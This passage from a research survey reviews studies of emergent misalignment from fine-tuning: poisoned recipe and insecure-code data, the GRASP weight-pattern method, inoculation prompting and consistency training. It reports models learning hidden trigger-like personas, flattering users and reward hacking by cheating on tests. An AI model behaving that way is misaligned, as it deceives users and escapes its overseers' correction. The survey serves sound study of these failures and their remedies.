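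Mixing in harmless examples has a similar effect. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that were for fish contained poison, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Unlike the moved coins in CoinRun, the harmless recipes were not counterexamples, because none contradicted the rule "fish means harm".

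Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25.0% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Fine-tuning on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code worked much better, reducing the rate with the Python format to about 0.4%. They emphasise that this is still above zero.

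### Finding the persona in the weights

If the persona never varies, balancing can't separate it from the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues look for it in the changes that fine-tuning makes to the network's weights. Their method, GRASP, has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model in the usual way, persona included.
2. In each weight matrix that changed, find the single pattern that accounts for the largest part of the change.
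3. Discard the fine-tuned version and start again from the pretrained model, this time blocking any change along those patterns.

The pattern in a weight matrix consists of two vectors, *u* and *v*, and the third stage subtracts it from each update *g*:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^\top \rangle\, uv^\top$$

GRASP assumes that the persona pushes the weights the same way in every example, while the task pushes them in many ways. Suppose 6,000 examples are split evenly among 20 kinds of security flaw, and each example pushes the weights one unit towards the persona and one unit towards its flaw. The pushes add up to 6,000 units towards the persona and 300 towards each flaw, so the persona is the largest pattern. The persona must also be improbable under the pretrained model, because improbable examples cause larger changes. GRASP only prevents the model from relying on the persona more,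 and doesn't remove what the model learned about it in pretraining.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested this on three datasets:

| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted effect | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers | – | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers | – | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Financial advice from Reddit, mostly right-leaning | Right-leaning answers on other political topics | 33.6% | 47.3% | 39.7% |

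The figures for misaligned answers exclude incoherent ones. When these are included, the figure is 59.1% for ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code and still 0.0% for GRASP. GRASP kept nearly all of the intended skill, producing insecure code 92.3% of the time, compared with 93.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. A version that used labelled answers to find the persona worked after one pass through the data, but the misalignment partly returned after a second.

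The Reddit result is less impressive than it looks, because the model's financial advice was still less substantive after fine-tuning with GRASP than before. It scored 0.99 out of 5 for substance, compared with 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.69 before any fine-tuning. The researchers also chose datasets where their assumptions were plausible. For a narrow task, the largest pattern could be the task itself, and they advise users to inspect the patterns before removing them. They measured misalignment with general questions, the kind of test that missed the fishing-trip problem.

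### Asking for the shortcut during training

*Inoculation prompting* changes the training instructions but not the examples or labels. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add a request for the unwanted behaviour to every training prompt, then omit it when the model is in use. If the request accounts for the behaviour, the model can fit the training data by following it, which reduces the pressure to change its default behaviour.

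One of their tests used restaurant reviews, which a model had to rate from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had 0, 1 or 2, so there were no counterexamples to reweight. The test data had the opposite correlation, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with prompts such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews," then left the prompts out at test time. The best of six such prompts recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. Even the worst did substantially better than normal fine-tuning followed by a warning about the cue at test time. Specific descriptions worked better than vague ones, and prompts that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, did much worse.

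The designer therefore still has to know the shortcut and describe it. The wording can also matter a lot. In a test on flattery, users proposed solutions to maths problems, and the model learned to agree with them. Telling it during training to "behave as if" the solution was correct reduced its later agreement with wrong solutions. Replacing "behave" with "respond" made the instruction much less effective.

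Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning. The correlation between how strongly a prompt did this and how much it helped was 0.90 on the reviews but 0.57 on flattery. The suggestion is also hard to follow for serious misbehaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such prompts often failed to produce harmful advice, possibly because the models refused.

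### How the unwanted behaviour comes back

The instruction can become a trigger for the unwanted behavior. Wichers and colleagues found that when the prompt told the inoculated review model to rely on ambiance, it did so more than an ordinary fine-tuned model. That may be acceptable, since users of a rating system are unlikely to ask for this. More seriously, Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts with a different or even opposite meaning can have the same effect.

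The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 questions with answers matching Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions in the training format. They then trained ten models with an inoculation prompt, the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time when given no instruction at test time. The researchers excluded one model on which inoculation failed, and the other nine nearly always called themselves Hitler when given the training instruction. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. Results varied widely between training runs. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and the persona returned only with instructions very similar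 to that prompt.

The problem is smaller when the model trains on answers it wrote itself. In one test, GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers. When another model had written those answers, the original instruction produced misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time. The rate was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them, and instructions with a harmless or opposite meaning no longer produced any misaligned answers. Not all other models benefited in this way.

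Several newer variants try to make the trigger harder to hit by accident:

- *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a selective version that narrows the set of triggers. In one test, the unwanted trait was writing in capital letters. It scored 90.6 out of 100 under the training instruction and 14.0 under other requests for it.
- *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a made-up word for a quarantined setting. Prompts that mentioned quarantine without using that word still raised the rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 51% on questions like those in training.
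- *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses a learned label that typed text can't reproduce. On a programming task, it removed the trigger for cheating on tests in two of three models. It failed on the flattery task, where its models agreed with wrong answers more often than under a rival form of inoculation.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Since people can't describe every shortcut, it would help if a model could correct itself. *Consistency training* rewards a model for giving similar answers across different samples or versions of a prompt, mostly without human labels. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven such methods on models first fine-tuned to misbehave. One of its four tests used the ambiance reviews.

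In five of the methods, the model generates its own new training answers, for example by revising a draft or choosing the answer it is most confident in. The other two, BCT and ACT, use pairs of prompts with and without a misleading cue. BCT trains the model to give the same answer to both prompts, and ACT trains it to have the same internal activations. The table shows how often the unwanted behaviour became less common across all seven methods, and the average change in percentage points for BCT and ACT.

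| Unwanted behaviour | Runs with improvement | Change with ACT | Change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on ambiance | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Agreeing with wrong answers | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |

On the reviews, consistency training had no systematic effect. BCT appeared to help and ACT to harm, but with 20 runs each, neither result is clearly distinguishable from chance. A likely reason for the lack of effect is that a model that always rates reviews mentioning ambiance highly is already consistent, so comparing its answers with one another can't reveal the mistake.

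Flattery usually became more common. Africa and Mani suggest that flattery is a stable habit, whereas reward hacking takes many forms. Choosing among answers seems to be part of the cause, because training a model on just one of its own answers to each prompt did not increase flattery. Choosing answers with a separate reward model did increase it, so an existing reward model is not a safe filter for flattery.

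The increase averaged 19.8 points for two Llama base models and was close to zero for the instruction-tuned versions. Earlier work had also found that ACT and BCT reduced flattery in ordinary chatbots. These methods train a model to answer a prompt containing the cue as it would answer the same prompt without it, which helps only if the answer without the cue is good.

### Do newer and larger models rely less on such cues?

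A model can also pick up a shortcut from a few examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning. If all the example sentences that mention a city are negative, it may call the next sentence about a city negative too. Song, Li and colleagues (2024) surveyed this research in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* and concluded that larger models were no less prone to such shortcuts and sometimes more so. One explanation was that larger models learn more from the examples in a prompt, including their accidental patterns. The models behind that conclusion are now several generations old.

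Measurements from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. Dubiński and colleagues gave GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1 the same mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations, and GPT-4.1 relied more on the cue:

| Misaligned answers when the prompt asked for a Python string | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

With the teaching data, the classroom prompt that affected GPT-4.1 had almost no effect on the older GPT-4o (0.3%). In the image tests by Hosseini and colleagues, however, a missing cue lowered detection about twice as much for the older GPT-4o-mini as for Qwen3.5. Those two models come from different companies and differ in much more than age.

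Africa and Mani included two models with 70 billion parameters, about nine times as many as their smallest Llama models. Consistency training eliminated emergent misalignment in the larger models but increased reward hacking, the reverse of its usual effect on the smaller ones. They had only one run per setting and call these results exploratory. The comparison shows how models of different sizes respond to a remedy, not how much they rely on a cue in the first place. To measure that reliance, researchers would have to fine-tune several sizes and generations of one model family on the same data, such as the ambiance reviews, and include the models released in 2026.
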